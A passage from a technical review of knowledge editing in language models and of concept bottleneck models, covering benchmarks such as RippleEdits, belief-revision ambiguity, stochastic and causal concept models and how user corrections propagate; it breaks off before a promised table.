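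A list of what should change and what should stay can't cover every fact. Huang and colleagues point out that two different edits to a model can give the same results on every listed fact but different results on an unlisted one. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited one, so they don't check, for example, whether changing the capital of France also changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

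### Judging an edit by stability alone

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested three editing methods on 100 single edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. AlphaEdit and SUIT build on the approach of MEMIT, an older method, but, to protect other knowledge, limit how the weights can change. The scores are the share of correct answers.

| Criterion | Calls for | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
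| Logical generalisation | Change | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | Change | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | Change | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Change | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | Stability | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | Stability | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT appear perfect when judged only on preservation, but the edited models drew the right logical conclusion only a fifth to a quarter of the time and got every question in the second compositionality test wrong. An editing method can get a perfect stability score by changing only the target fact, which is also what a standard concept bottleneck model does.

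A preservation score of 1.000 is weak evidence even of stability, because the edits about popular subjects have only about one preservation question for every two edits. They have almost eight relation-specificity questions per edit, and on those AlphaEdit and SUIT score only 0.597 and 0.500.

Comparing methods on this benchmark is also difficult because it scores only edits that passed a check that the new fact had taken hold. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that different methods may therefore be scored on different sets of edits. In its example, a modified version of MEMIT seemed to do worse on logical generalisation, but the difference disappeared when only the edits that had succeeded under both versions were compared.

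Huang and colleagues got very different results with 839 edits, made in batches of ten. On a version of Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation but only 41.4% on preservation. Their own method scored 72.1% and 63.8%. However, they gave every method the neighbouring facts to edit along with the main one. Their test therefore measures how well a method applies a list of edits that someone has already written, while Park and colleagues measured how many of the consequences a model picks up from the edited fact alone.

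*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on identical subjects and checks separately that each edit was applied. Retrieval, which leaves the weights alone and supplies the new fact as text when someone asks a question, did best. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.438 on RippleEdits, which is still low, while AlphaEdit scored 0.168. Cohen and colleagues also got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt. Models seem to work out more of a fact's consequences when the fact is in the prompt than when it has been edited into their weights.

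### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Cohen and colleagues mostly mean something different by "ripple effects" than Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) do in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*. Cohen and colleagues mean the changes that ought to follow from an edit (intended propagation), so for them a good edit produces ripple effects. Wang and colleagues call the ripple effect a side effect that editing methods "aim to eliminate", because they are concerned with damage to the model's memory of other facts (collateral change). When they describe RippleEdits, they accept that logically derived facts should change.

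The confusion persists in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), which defines ripple effects as unintended changes and cites Cohen and colleagues for the term. But the paper also says that some of these effects may help a model generalise.

The choice of definition has practical consequences. Wang and colleagues measure the ripple effect by comparing the model's performance on known facts before and after an edit, then retrain the model on the facts where performance dropped most. Their formulas don't exclude facts that should have changed. If the collection of facts still has Messi playing in the French league, and the edit has correctly moved him to the American one, the measure counts this as damage and the retraining may undo it. Baser and colleagues measure how far the model's answers to other questions shift, which also doesn't separate intended changes from unintended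 ones. Both measures need a list of intended changes before they can be used to measure harm.

### When an edit can come true in several ways

Two careful people can write different lists for the same edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how to change one's beliefs on learning something new. Suppose we learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from some other country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places.

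A natural answer is to change as little as possible. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief revision, describes this as a central idea of the AGM model, the first widely accepted formal account of rational revision. But this principle doesn't help much with Obama and Trudeau, because making Obama Canadian and making Trudeau American each change one person's nationality. The original AGM rules also don't specify how a revision should depend on earlier ones, which matters when a user corrects several concepts in turn. Conditioning avoids this problem, because learning two facts in either order gives the same probabilities.

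RippleEdits contains a good example of the ambiguity. Under relation specificity, giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should leave Prince's mother unchanged. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a logical generalisation rule that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe had a different mother, the rule gives Prince a new mother, although one could equally give Carminowe a new one, or let the two be half-brothers and change neither mother.

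Liu, Yu and colleagues argue in *EVEDIT* (2024) that an edit has no definite boundary until someone says which old facts to hold fixed. They call these facts the "deduction anchor". Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. If we hold fixed that Tokyo is in Japan, the tower is now in Japan, but if we instead hold fixed that the tower is in France, then Tokyo is in France. If we keep both facts, the tower is in two countries, and if we keep neither, we can't say which country it is in. Liu and colleagues think that earlier work often kept too few or too many old facts, and they count RippleEdits as keeping too many.

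Researchers have proposed describing an event that would make the new fact true. They found that a language model was more certain of its answers to related questions when it read such a description than when it read the fact alone. This helps somewhat, but the answers may still be wrong, and whoever writes the description has already chosen one of the possible explanations for the fact. Describing an event is also useful for concept edits, because "Someone dyed her fingers" gives a much clearer list of what should change and what should stay than "yellow fingers = 1" does.

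### When experts disagree

Sometimes we know which concept should change but not by how much. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should affect the probability that the species is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about the size of the effect. If half say 5% and half say 40%, the average is 22.5%, which none of them believes.

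Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building a small artificial world in which the right answer was known. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They then edited facts in the model and compared its new probabilities with those of a Bayesian model that had seen the same data and the same edit.

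The language model learned the edited facts almost perfectly, and its accuracy on facts about other subjects stayed at 90% or more. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. This pattern is more extreme than the one in the SUIT results, and the links between facts here are only probable. The model was small, so larger models might do better, and the researchers tried only one editing method.

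The Bayesian standard also has limits. Learning that someone is an architect is evidence about where they studied, but the formulas estimate a person's education only from sentences about their education. Editing a person's occupation therefore doesn't change the causes of that occupation, such as education. That would be right if the edit described a hypothetical change of occupation, but not if it corrected a mistake about the occupation. Hase and colleagues also assume they know the causal graph, which is possible because they built the world it describes.

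Outside such a world, experts may draw different graphs. Suppose one knee specialist thinks bone spurs contribute to joint-space narrowing, while another thinks that arthritis causes both and that neither affects the other. When a user asks what would happen if a surgeon removed the spurs, the first specialist would list narrowing under "may change" and the second would list it under "must stay".

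### When data cannot settle the direction of an arrow

More data of the same kind may not resolve such a disagreement. In the smoking example, we can describe the patients equally well with the arrow from smoking to yellow fingers reversed. In the reversed description, 31% of patients have yellow fingers, and 77% of those with yellow fingers smoke, compared with 8.7% of those without. Under both descriptions, 24% of all patients are smokers with yellow fingers, and every other combination is also equally common, so we couldn't tell the two apart with any number of patient records.

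The two graphs give different results for dye, however. With the original arrow, dye changes neither smoking nor lung cancer. With the arrow reversed, it would raise their probabilities to 0.77 and 0.159. We reject the reversed arrow because we know how smoking stains fingers, which we didn't learn from the table of patients. A user may have no such knowledge about bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. Methods for learning a causal graph can work out the direction of some arrows from data, but often not all.

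The direction of an arrow doesn't matter for a correction, because conditioning uses only the probability of each combination of values, which is the same whichever way the arrow points. For a hypothetical change, a concept at the end of an arrow whose direction is uncertain belongs under "may change", with a note of what each graph predicts.

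## Propagating an edit through learned correlations

Conditioning on a correction requires an estimate of how the concepts vary together for a given input, which a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) doesn't have. The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM), which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced with the yellow warbler example, learns this estimate as a normal distribution. Some later methods extend the SCBM, and others get a similar estimate in other ways.

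### A normal distribution over the logits

A standard CBM computes one logit for each concept. An SCBM computes a mean logit for each concept and also a covariance matrix, which is a table with one row and one column per concept. Together they define a multivariate normal distribution over the list of logits, η:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The diagonal entries of Σ are variances, which measure how far each logit is likely to be from its mean. The other entries are covariances. A positive covariance between "primary colour: yellow" and "yellow crown" means that if the first logit is above its mean, the second probably is too. The covariance describes a single photograph, not birds in general. If the network has underestimated how yellow this bird's body is, it has probably also underestimated how yellow its crown is.

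To predict a label, the SCBM draws 100 lists of logits from the distribution. It converts each logit into a probability and uses that probability to draw a 0 or 1 for the corresponding concept. The label predictor computes an output from each list of zeros and ones, and the SCBM averages these outputs.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested two versions. One learns a single global covariance matrix for all photographs, which a person can inspect. The other computes a new matrix for each photograph, so it can link body and crown strongly for a warbler and weakly for a goldfinch. With 112 bird concepts, that means 6,328 extra numbers per photograph. The researchers recommend the second version unless there is good reason to think the links are the same for every input.

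### How training sets the covariances

The training loss has three parts:

−log [average over samples of p(c | η)] + λ₁ × (label loss) + λ₂ × (size of the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹).

The first part trains the network to learn which concepts go together. For each sampled list of logits, p(c | η) is the probability that every concept takes its true value. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the bird is equally likely to be yellow all over or to have no yellow at all. If the body and crown each have an independent 0.5 probability of being yellow, the true pair of values has a probability of 0.25. If the two logits are both very high in half of the samples and both very low in the other half, the true pair has a probability near 1 in one half and near 0 in the other, which averages to about 0.5. The loss is therefore lower when the logits move together.

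The second part penalises wrong labels. The third is a penalty on the precision matrix, Σ⁻¹, where a zero means that two logits are independent once we know all the others. If crown and belly vary together only because both follow the body, their entry in the precision matrix can be zero while their covariance stays positive. The penalty therefore discourages direct links between concepts whose correlation other concepts already explain, but an edit to the belly can still change the crown.

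Vandenhirtz and colleagues set λ₂ to 1 for the per-input version and to 0 for the global one, which starts from the covariances in the training data. The penalty's strength made little difference, although the per-input version overfitted slightly without the penalty. None of the three parts involves an edit, so training never tests whether the covariances give good results when a user corrects a concept.

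### From one edited logit to the others

Let S be the set of concepts that the user edits, and let η′ be their new logits. The standard formulas for a normal distribution then give a new mean and covariance for the remaining concepts, R:

new mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

new covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

When only one concept is edited, the first formula moves each other logit by the shift in the edited logit, multiplied by the covariance between the two logits and divided by the variance of the edited one.

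Suppose, using invented numbers, that every variance is 1 and the model also has a concept "leafy background". The user sets "primary colour: yellow" to 1, and the SCBM raises that concept's logit by 2.576.

| Concept | Covariance with the edited concept | Mean logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary colour yellow | 1 (its variance) | −1.00 → 1.58 | 0.27 → set to 1 |
| Yellow crown | 0.8 | −0.50 → 1.56 | 0.38 → 0.83 |
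| Leafy background | 0.5 | −1.00 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.57 |

The crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.576 = 2.06 and the background's by 0.5 × 2.576 = 1.29. The probabilities in the table come from the mean logits. The SCBM instead averages over the whole distribution, which gives 0.81 for the crown and 0.56 for the background after the edit.

The edit also reduces the crown's variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the background's to 0.75, whatever value the user supplies.

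If the user edits several concepts, the term Σ_SS⁻¹ prevents double counting. Suppose the user corrects "primary colour: yellow" and "yellow belly". These concepts have a covariance of 0.9 with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.8 with the crown. If both logits rise by 2, adding their separate effects would raise the crown's logit by 3.2, but the formula raises it by only 1.68 because the second correction adds little to the first.

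### How far to move the edited logit

The user supplies a 1, so the SCBM needs a rule for converting it to a logit, η′. One option is the percentile rule from standard CBMs, which sets the logit of a present concept to the 95th percentile. In an SCBM, however, the size and direction of the shift in the logit affect every linked concept.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the percentile rule can move the logit the wrong way. Suppose the logit for "primary colour: yellow" is 3 and the 95th percentile is 2. When a user confirms that the bird is yellow, the rule lowers the logit by 1. In the example above, this would lower the crown's logit by 0.8 and its probability from 0.38 to 0.21. Too large a shift is also harmful, because it overrides the network's predictions from the photograph.

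Their own rule uses a 99% confidence region, a range of plausible logits around the mean. Within this region, the SCBM picks the logits that make the user's values most probable, moving each logit only in the direction of the correction. For one concept, the region extends 2.576 standard deviations either side of the mean, which is the number used in the example. On the bird photographs (the CUB dataset), this rule worked better than percentiles, and confidence levels other than 99% gave similar results.

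But with one edited concept, the most probable logit is always at the edge of the region, so the shift is 2.576 standard deviations whether the user has overturned the prediction or confirmed it. If the model already gave "primary colour: yellow" a probability of 0.95, confirming it would add little information, yet it would still raise the probability of the crown concept from 0.38 to 0.83.

Park criticises the SCBM for conditioning on one chosen logit instead of on the user's answer, and gives the formula for an exact update, which weights every possible logit by how likely it was to produce the answer "yellow". In the example, the exact update raises the crown's probability only from 0.40 to 0.49 and the background's from 0.30 to 0.35, where each figure is an average over the logit distribution. If the model was already 95% sure of the primary colour, the user's confirmation changes the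 crown's probability by about 0.01.

The SCBM's shift is thus much larger than its own probability model justifies, at least with these variances. It also raises the background's probability above 0.5, so the model now classifies the concept as present, which the exact update doesn't do. In Park's experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday photographs, the SCBM's label accuracy fell after the first few corrections, which Park attributes to oversized shifts. These shifts do less harm with birds, probably because CUB gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, so one feature often does strongly predict another.

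### When the background should change

The formula raises both the crown and the background because each has a positive covariance with the edited concept. It makes the same update whether the edit represents painting the bird or taking a closer look at it. If the bird was painted, both increases are collateral changes.

When the edit is a correction, the predicted value for the crown should usually rise. The background is harder to judge. If many yellow species live among leaves, a yellow body is some evidence of a leafy background, and a small increase in the leafy-background value is reasonable when the background is out of focus. But if someone uses the model on museum specimens in front of a plain wall, the same increase is a collateral change. The covariance comes from the training photographs and doesn't show which of these situations the user is in.

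A clearly visible background should hardly change in either case. The per-input SCBM can keep the change small by giving the background's logit a small variance. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 and the same correlation of 0.5, the edit raises the background's probability only from 0.27 to 0.32. An extreme mean logit has a similar effect. If it is −6, the original shift of 1.29 raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.009. A global matrix has the same variance for sharp and blurred backgrounds, so only an extreme mean logit can keep the change small for the sharp ones.

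### Accuracy before and after edits

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the SCBM with other models on synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. They generated the synthetic data from a normal distribution over 100 logits with a fixed covariance matrix, which closely matches what the global SCBM assumes. For CIFAR-10, they used a language model to generate 143 concepts and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to label which photographs had them. The table gives percentages correct before any edits. Here the standard CBM passes zeros and ones to the label predictor, as the SCBM does.

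| Model | Synthetic: concepts / label | CUB: concepts / label | CIFAR-10: concepts / label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 61.4 / 58.4 | 95.0 / 67.7 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 62.2 / 59.6 | 95.3 / 69.2 | 85.3 / 68.9 |
| SCBM, global | 61.6 / 58.4 | 95.0 / 68.2 | 85.9 / 70.7 |
| SCBM, per-input | 62.4 / 59.0 | 95.2 / 69.9 | 86.0 / 71.7 |

The differences are small, so learning the covariances at least does not make predictions worse. The gaps are larger when users correct concepts, which the tests simulate with a program that corrects the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, then the next closest, and so on. Concept and label accuracy both rose faster for the SCBM than for the standard CBM on all three datasets. The global version was slightly ahead on the synthetic data, and the per-input version was slightly ahead on the photographs.

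Park repeated the comparison. On CUB, label accuracy after five corrections was 76.8% for the standard CBM and 87.5% for the SCBM. The SCBM's accuracy depended heavily on which concepts were corrected, and reached only about 76% when the program picked five at random.

Propagation also spreads the user's mistakes. Park flipped some of the user's answers at random and averaged label accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections on CUB. With a tenth of the answers wrong, the SCBM still beat the standard CBM, 94.2% to 92.9%. With a fifth wrong, the two were about level, at 82.7% and 83.0%.

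The autoregressive CBM, an earlier model that also learns how concepts vary together, improved faster than the standard CBM as the user corrected concepts, but it mostly lagged behind the SCBM. It caught up or moved ahead only when the user had corrected nearly all the concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this late gain to its label predictor, which was trained on the true concept values. The two models took about the same time to train, but the autoregressive CBM took 15 times as long as the SCBM to process the CUB test set.

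That comparison covers only ordinary predictions, but edits are slower for an SCBM because it has to search the confidence region for each photograph. Park measured 0.7 to 1.2 seconds for a step that corrected ten concepts in each of 512 photographs, compared with about a thousandth of a second for a standard CBM. The delay is a nuisance in large experiments, but someone correcting a single photograph would probably not notice it.

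### What the concept curves count

A concept-accuracy curve could rise simply because the user has filled in more of the right answers. Vandenhirtz and colleagues don't state whether their curves include the edited concepts, but the curves almost certainly do. In a standard CBM, the untouched concepts never change, so a curve that left out the edited ones would stay roughly flat when the program picks concepts at random. The researchers describe all the curves in that test as less steep than before, which suggests that even the standard CBM's curve rises.

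Once a user has corrected 28 of the 112 bird concepts, a quarter of the scored concepts are therefore correct automatically. The gap between the SCBM and the standard CBM is still informative because the edited concepts are correct in both, but it measures only the net effect on the rest. A model that fixed three unedited concepts and broke two would get the same score as one that fixed a single concept and broke none.

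Propagating an edit can make a model's concept predictions worse overall. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the concept score of an SCBM dipped slightly after the first corrections before it recovered. Every correction was true, so the edits probably made the predictions for uncorrected concepts worse. The paper uses the percentile rule, so some of the shifts may have gone in the wrong direction.

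### Other ways to learn the links

The autoregressive CBM (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) models how concepts vary together without using a normal distribution. It puts the concepts in a fixed order and predicts each one from the photograph and all the concepts before it. Correcting a concept directly changes the predictions for those after it. To update the concepts before it, the model has to draw many complete lists of concept values and give more weight to those that fit the correction, a method called importance sampling.

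Suppose "yellow crown" comes first, with a probability of 0.4, and "primary colour: yellow" has a probability of 0.6 if the crown is yellow and 0.05 if it isn't. The user then corrects the primary colour to yellow. Of 100 sampled lists, about 40 have a yellow crown and get a weight of 0.6 each, for a total of 24. The other 60 get 0.05 each, for a total of 3. The new probability of a yellow crown is 24 / 27, or about 0.89. This is proper conditioning, but the sampling takes time, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the SCBM as a way to avoid the slow autoregressive structure.

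Park gets an exact answer without sampling by assuming that each photograph belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with a typical profile of concepts. Suppose a "yellow" class has probability 0.3 and the other class 0.7. In the yellow class, body and crown are each yellow with probability 0.8. In the other class, the body is yellow with probability 0.05 and the crown with probability 0.2. When the user confirms a yellow body, the class weights become 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The yellow class is now 87% likely, and the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.38 to 0.72. The probability of a concept that is equally common in both classes doesn't change.

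This model reached 96.9% label accuracy on CUB after five corrections, compared with 87.5% for the SCBM. CUB suits the model unusually well because it has one profile per species. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the model averaged 84.5% and the SCBM 83.0% across all numbers of corrections.

Another approach trains a network to revise the concept values directly, without using a probability distribution. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated corrections on training photographs. After each correction, a small network received the current values, including the corrected ones, and learned to predict the true values of all the concepts. The method then restores the user's values, so the network can't overwrite them.

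On CUB, Singhi and colleagues corrected concepts in groups. With the extra network, the usual measure of concept error fell to a tenth of its starting value after 11 corrections, compared with 23 without it. On the animal photographs, the same drop took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. The gain was much smaller on a set of celebrity faces, which had only eight concepts, and those were rather noisy.

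The order of corrections during training affects what the network learns. A network trained on corrections to the most uncertain concepts did worse on random corrections than one trained on random corrections. A doctor who always checks the same few signs first would make corrections in an order that matches neither kind of training.

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses a simpler method. It represents each concept as a vector and replaces the value of a concept the user hasn't corrected with the average of the corrected values among its nearest neighbours. If the user has corrected none of those neighbours, the original prediction stays. The replacement discards the photograph's evidence for that concept. If "yellow body" were the only corrected neighbour of "yellow crown", correcting a goldfinch's body to yellow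 would set its crown to fully yellow, however clearly the photograph showed a black cap.

Whether propagating an edit helped depended on the quality of the vectors. Vectors that recorded which concepts occur together in the training data improved label accuracy on CUB when the user had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Vectors that Raman and colleagues took from inside trained networks lowered it by up to 10%. In one of their tests, each handwritten digit always had its own colour, yet the vectors from one kind of concept model failed to match digit and colour for 13% of the concepts. A network can evidently predict concepts well without giving related concepts similar vectors.

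*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes Graph CBMs, which learn a network of links between concepts and repeatedly mix each concept's score with those of its neighbours. If body and crown are linked only to each other, with equal weights, and we ignore the formula's final non-linear step, one round of mixing replaces both scores with their average. A body score of 0.27 and a crown score of 0.40 both become 0.34. If the user sets the body to 1, both become 0.70. This raises the crown's score, but it also lowers the body's score from the value the user set. Singhi and colleagues avoid this by restoring the user's value.

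Xu and colleagues found that very dense graphs smooth out the differences between concepts when the concepts have no human labels. Adding a graph to a standard CBM raised label accuracy on CUB from 78.5% to 80.0% but lowered the concept score from 70.4% to 68.3%, so higher label accuracy doesn't guarantee better concepts. Some of their editing results are also weak evidence about real users, because in the tests without human concept labels, the program chose each edit using the photograph's true class, which a user making a correction may not know.

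### Adding covariances to a finished model

All the SCBM results so far come from models that learned their covariances along with everything else. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained CBM and train only a small additional part that computes the covariance matrix. The frozen CBM supplies the mean logits.

On CUB this took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for a full SCBM. Label accuracy was 68.4%, against 67.4% for the original CBM. Averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, accuracy was 96.8%, about the same as the full SCBM's 96.7% and better than the original's 95.5%. The full SCBM still did better after only a few corrections, which is when propagation is most useful. Simulating corrections while training the covariances raised the average to 97.0% but took 14,084 seconds, longer than training a full SCBM.

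Hoffmann and colleagues stress that a user can switch the new part off and recover the original predictions exactly. This could matter in a hospital whose regulator has approved the original model. It also makes collateral changes easier to find, because someone can make the same correction with the part on and off and see which concepts differ. But they tested only on CUB, where the links between concepts are unusually regular.

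### Edits that reach unnamed variables

A concept list may leave out things that the label depends on, so some models add unnamed residual variables that the network learns for itself. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that such a side channel can raise accuracy but makes a model harder to interpret and correct. For example, if "yellow crown" is missing from the concepts, a residual variable may carry that information. A correction to the body would then leave the residual variable at its old value, and the label predictor would receive conflicting evidence.

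In October 2026, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* put the concepts and the residual variables into one normal distribution. The formula for the crown now also updates the residual variables, according to their covariances with the corrected concept. The researchers tested this by cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the animal concepts from 85 to 9. With 20 residual variables, label accuracy before any edits was 68.2% on the birds and 91.8% on the animals, compared with 49.0% and 68.4% for an SCBM. A simple classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts got only 76.2%, so the residual variables must have carried information that those concepts lacked.

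Corrections can have little effect when the side channel is large. With 500 residual variables and ordinary training, correcting the concepts barely changed label accuracy, because the label predictor could rely on the residual variables instead. The researchers fixed this by adding a loss term that penalises wrong labels after all the named concepts have been corrected and the residual variables updated. With this term, corrections worked about as well with 500 residual variables as with 20.

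But the extra term rewards only a correct label. Neither it nor the user can check whether the residual variables changed in the right way. One of them might stand for the colour of the crown, the leaves behind the bird, or a mixture of both. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such unnamed variables as a shared representation that may carry information about both the concepts and the label. Because the variables have no names, a user can't list which ones should change and which should stay the same.

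The covariance matrix helps somewhat by showing which residual variables will respond to a given correction and how strongly. The researchers found that these patterns differed between variables and between photographs, and they left interpreting each variable to later work. They also warn that a residual variable may correlate with a concept across many photographs but have little covariance with it within any one of them, in which case correcting the concept won't change the variable.

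A user can at least measure how much a correction's effect depends on the unnamed residual variables by making the correction twice, once with those variables free to update and once with them held at their old values. If the label changes only in the first case, the change depended on the residual variables. In a medical setting, that would be a good reason to re-examine the patient before accepting the new label.

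## Propagating an edit along a causal graph

Unlike the covariances in an SCBM, a causal graph shows which concepts affect which. A model that computes each concept from its causes can update the effects of an edited concept without changing its causes, as a hypothetical change requires. The result can only be as good as the graph, which may come from data, experts or a language model.

### Learning a graph from two copies of each concept

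Suppose smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes a cough. A model without this causal order might use bronchitis to predict the cough and the cough to predict bronchitis, so it can't compute either one first. Dominici and colleagues' Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) avoids this loop by keeping two copies of every concept.

An encoder first turns the photograph into one latent vector, a list of unlabeled numbers, for each concept. The network makes a first estimate of each concept from its vector, much as a standard CBM would. A second layer then predicts every concept again, using its latent vector and the first estimates of the other concepts. Information flows only from the first layer to the second. During training, the true labels replace the first estimates, so the second layer learns from correct values how the concepts depend on one another.

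An adjacency matrix A records how strongly each concept depends on each of the others. For the three concepts above it might look like this, with arrows running from the concept in the row to the concept in the column:

| From / to | Smoking | Bronchitis | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bronchitis | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Cough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns these weights along with everything else. To keep the graph sparse, it sets every weight below a threshold to zero. To discourage loops, the training loss includes the penalty

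Tr[(I + (β/k) A·A)^k] − k,

where k is the number of concepts, β is a positive constant, I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal, A·A squares each weight, and Tr adds up the diagonal. Multiplying a matrix like this by itself joins arrows into longer routes, and the diagonal collects the routes that end where they began. A graph without loops has no such routes, so the diagonal adds up to exactly k and the penalty is zero. An arrow from cough back to bronchitis would make it positive. Training doesn't always remove every loop, so the model deletes the weakest arrows in any that remain.

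At test time the model "unfolds" the graph. It predicts smoking from smoking's latent vector, then bronchitis from smoking and bronchitis's own latent vector, then the cough from bronchitis. An edit can therefore propagate along any number of arrows, rather than only one as in the two-layer version.

To make a do-intervention on bronchitis, the model fixes the value of bronchitis and sets its column to zero. This deletes the 0.9, so smoking no longer affects bronchitis. The bronchitis row doesn't change, so the cough still responds through the 0.7. Smoking can't change, because the model has already computed it. The same edit can have different effects in different photographs, because each concept passes its children part of its latent vector as well as its value.

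### Gains on untouched concepts

Dominici and colleagues tested corrections on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They scored only the final label and the concepts that the program had not corrected. This is a better measure than the SCBM's concept curves, which almost certainly include the corrected concepts too.

After seven corrections, accuracy on the remaining concepts and the label had risen by about 15 percentage points. A standard CBM caught up only after the program had corrected every concept, when only the label was left to score.

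The text reports a gain of up to about 25 points for concepts alone, but that number is probably a mistake. The vertical axis in the plot of that result has a mark every 2 points and the last mark is 10, so the curve can't go much above 12. A gain of about 10 points is the safer reading. The plot for the 15-point result has a mark every 5 points and its last mark is also 10, which is just about compatible with the text.

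Even that gain was measured from an artificially low baseline, because the researchers first disturbed the photographs to make the model's predictions worse. This left more errors for a correction to repair. On undisturbed photographs, a Causal CGM was slightly less accurate than a standard CBM, at 78.2% against 79.0% over all concepts and the label.

The researchers also added a term to the training loss that rewards edits for having large effects. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, setting a concept to 1 instead of 0 changed the model's other predictions by an average of 6.9 points without the term and 17.5 points with it. The term rewards large changes whether or not they are appropriate, so the size of an edit's effect in these models partly reflects the researchers' decision to make edits powerful.

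### What would make the lipstick changes correct

In the lipstick example, the model initially classifies a smiling face with high cheekbones as "not attractive" and without "heavy makeup". Setting "wearing lipstick" to 1 switches on both "attractive" and "heavy makeup".

Dominici and colleagues publish two graphs for CelebA, and only one can produce this result. In the graph the model learned, heavy makeup leads to attractiveness, which leads to lipstick, so editing lipstick can't change the other two. The researchers got the other graph by running a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a causal graph from data, on the concept labels. In that graph, lipstick leads to attractiveness, and both lead to heavy makeup. The paper's main diagram shows the first graph, which may confuse readers who compare it with the example.

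Even the second graph doesn't fully explain the result. According to the logic rules that the researchers extracted from it, "oval face" should also have switched on, but it stayed off. The researchers warn that these rules describe the model's general behaviour and that information from a particular photograph can override them.

Whether the two changes are correct depends on what the user meant by the edit.

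| Meaning of "wearing lipstick = 1" | "Heavy makeup" switches on | "Attractive" switches on |
|---|---|---|
| The person is wearing lipstick and the model missed it | Correct if lipstick makes heavy makeup likely enough, given the rest of the photograph | Correct if people who label such photographs usually call similar faces with lipstick attractive |
| Someone puts lipstick on the person | Incorrect | Correct if the lipstick itself would change the labellers' judgement |
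| The user is testing the model | Correct if the model's own equations lead to it | Correct if the model's own equations lead to it |

The hypothetical change to "attractive" can be defended, because in CelebA this concept records somebody's opinion of a face, and lipstick could plausibly affect that opinion. Showing labellers the same face with and without lipstick would test this. The correlation in CelebA can't show whether lipstick has an effect, because the people wearing it differ from the others in many other ways.

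The graph describes the model's reasoning, not the world, and Dominici and colleagues add that training on the same data can produce different graphs. They suggest inspecting several models and keeping one that meets a requirement such as fairness. Differences between graphs are fine when an edit is meant to test the model's reasoning, but they are a problem when it is meant as a correction. Correcting the lipstick concept would update the prediction for heavy makeup in one CelebA model but not in the other, although the fact about the person is the same.

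### A graph meant to match the world

De Felice and colleagues want the arrows to match real causes. Their Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Model, or C2BM, also begins with an encoder that produces a latent vector for each concept. The model predicts the concepts at the top of the graph directly from these vectors. It computes every other concept as a weighted sum of its parents:

Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ, where the sum runs over the parents of Vᵢ.

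The weights θ depend on the input. For each concept, a small extra network (a hypernetwork) reads the latent vector and outputs the weights for that one photograph or patient. Suppose that for one patient it produces

shortness of breath = 0.6 × bronchitis + 0.3 × lung cancer.

If bronchitis has a weight of 0.6, raising it from 0.2 to 1 raises shortness of breath by 0.48. If another patient's data gives bronchitis a weight of 0.2, the same edit adds only 0.16. A user can see how much each parent contributed, but the explanation applies only to that patient.

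Building the graph takes two stages. First, an algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search looks for the links that best fit the data, leaving a link's direction open when the data don't determine it. Then a language model, given relevant documents, either assigns each open link a direction or removes it as spurious. The researchers ask the model each question ten times and keep the most common answer.

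To test this process, they needed data with a known graph, so they drew 10,000 examples from each of five published networks. They also used images of coloured digits. The table shows how many arrows were wrong at each stage.

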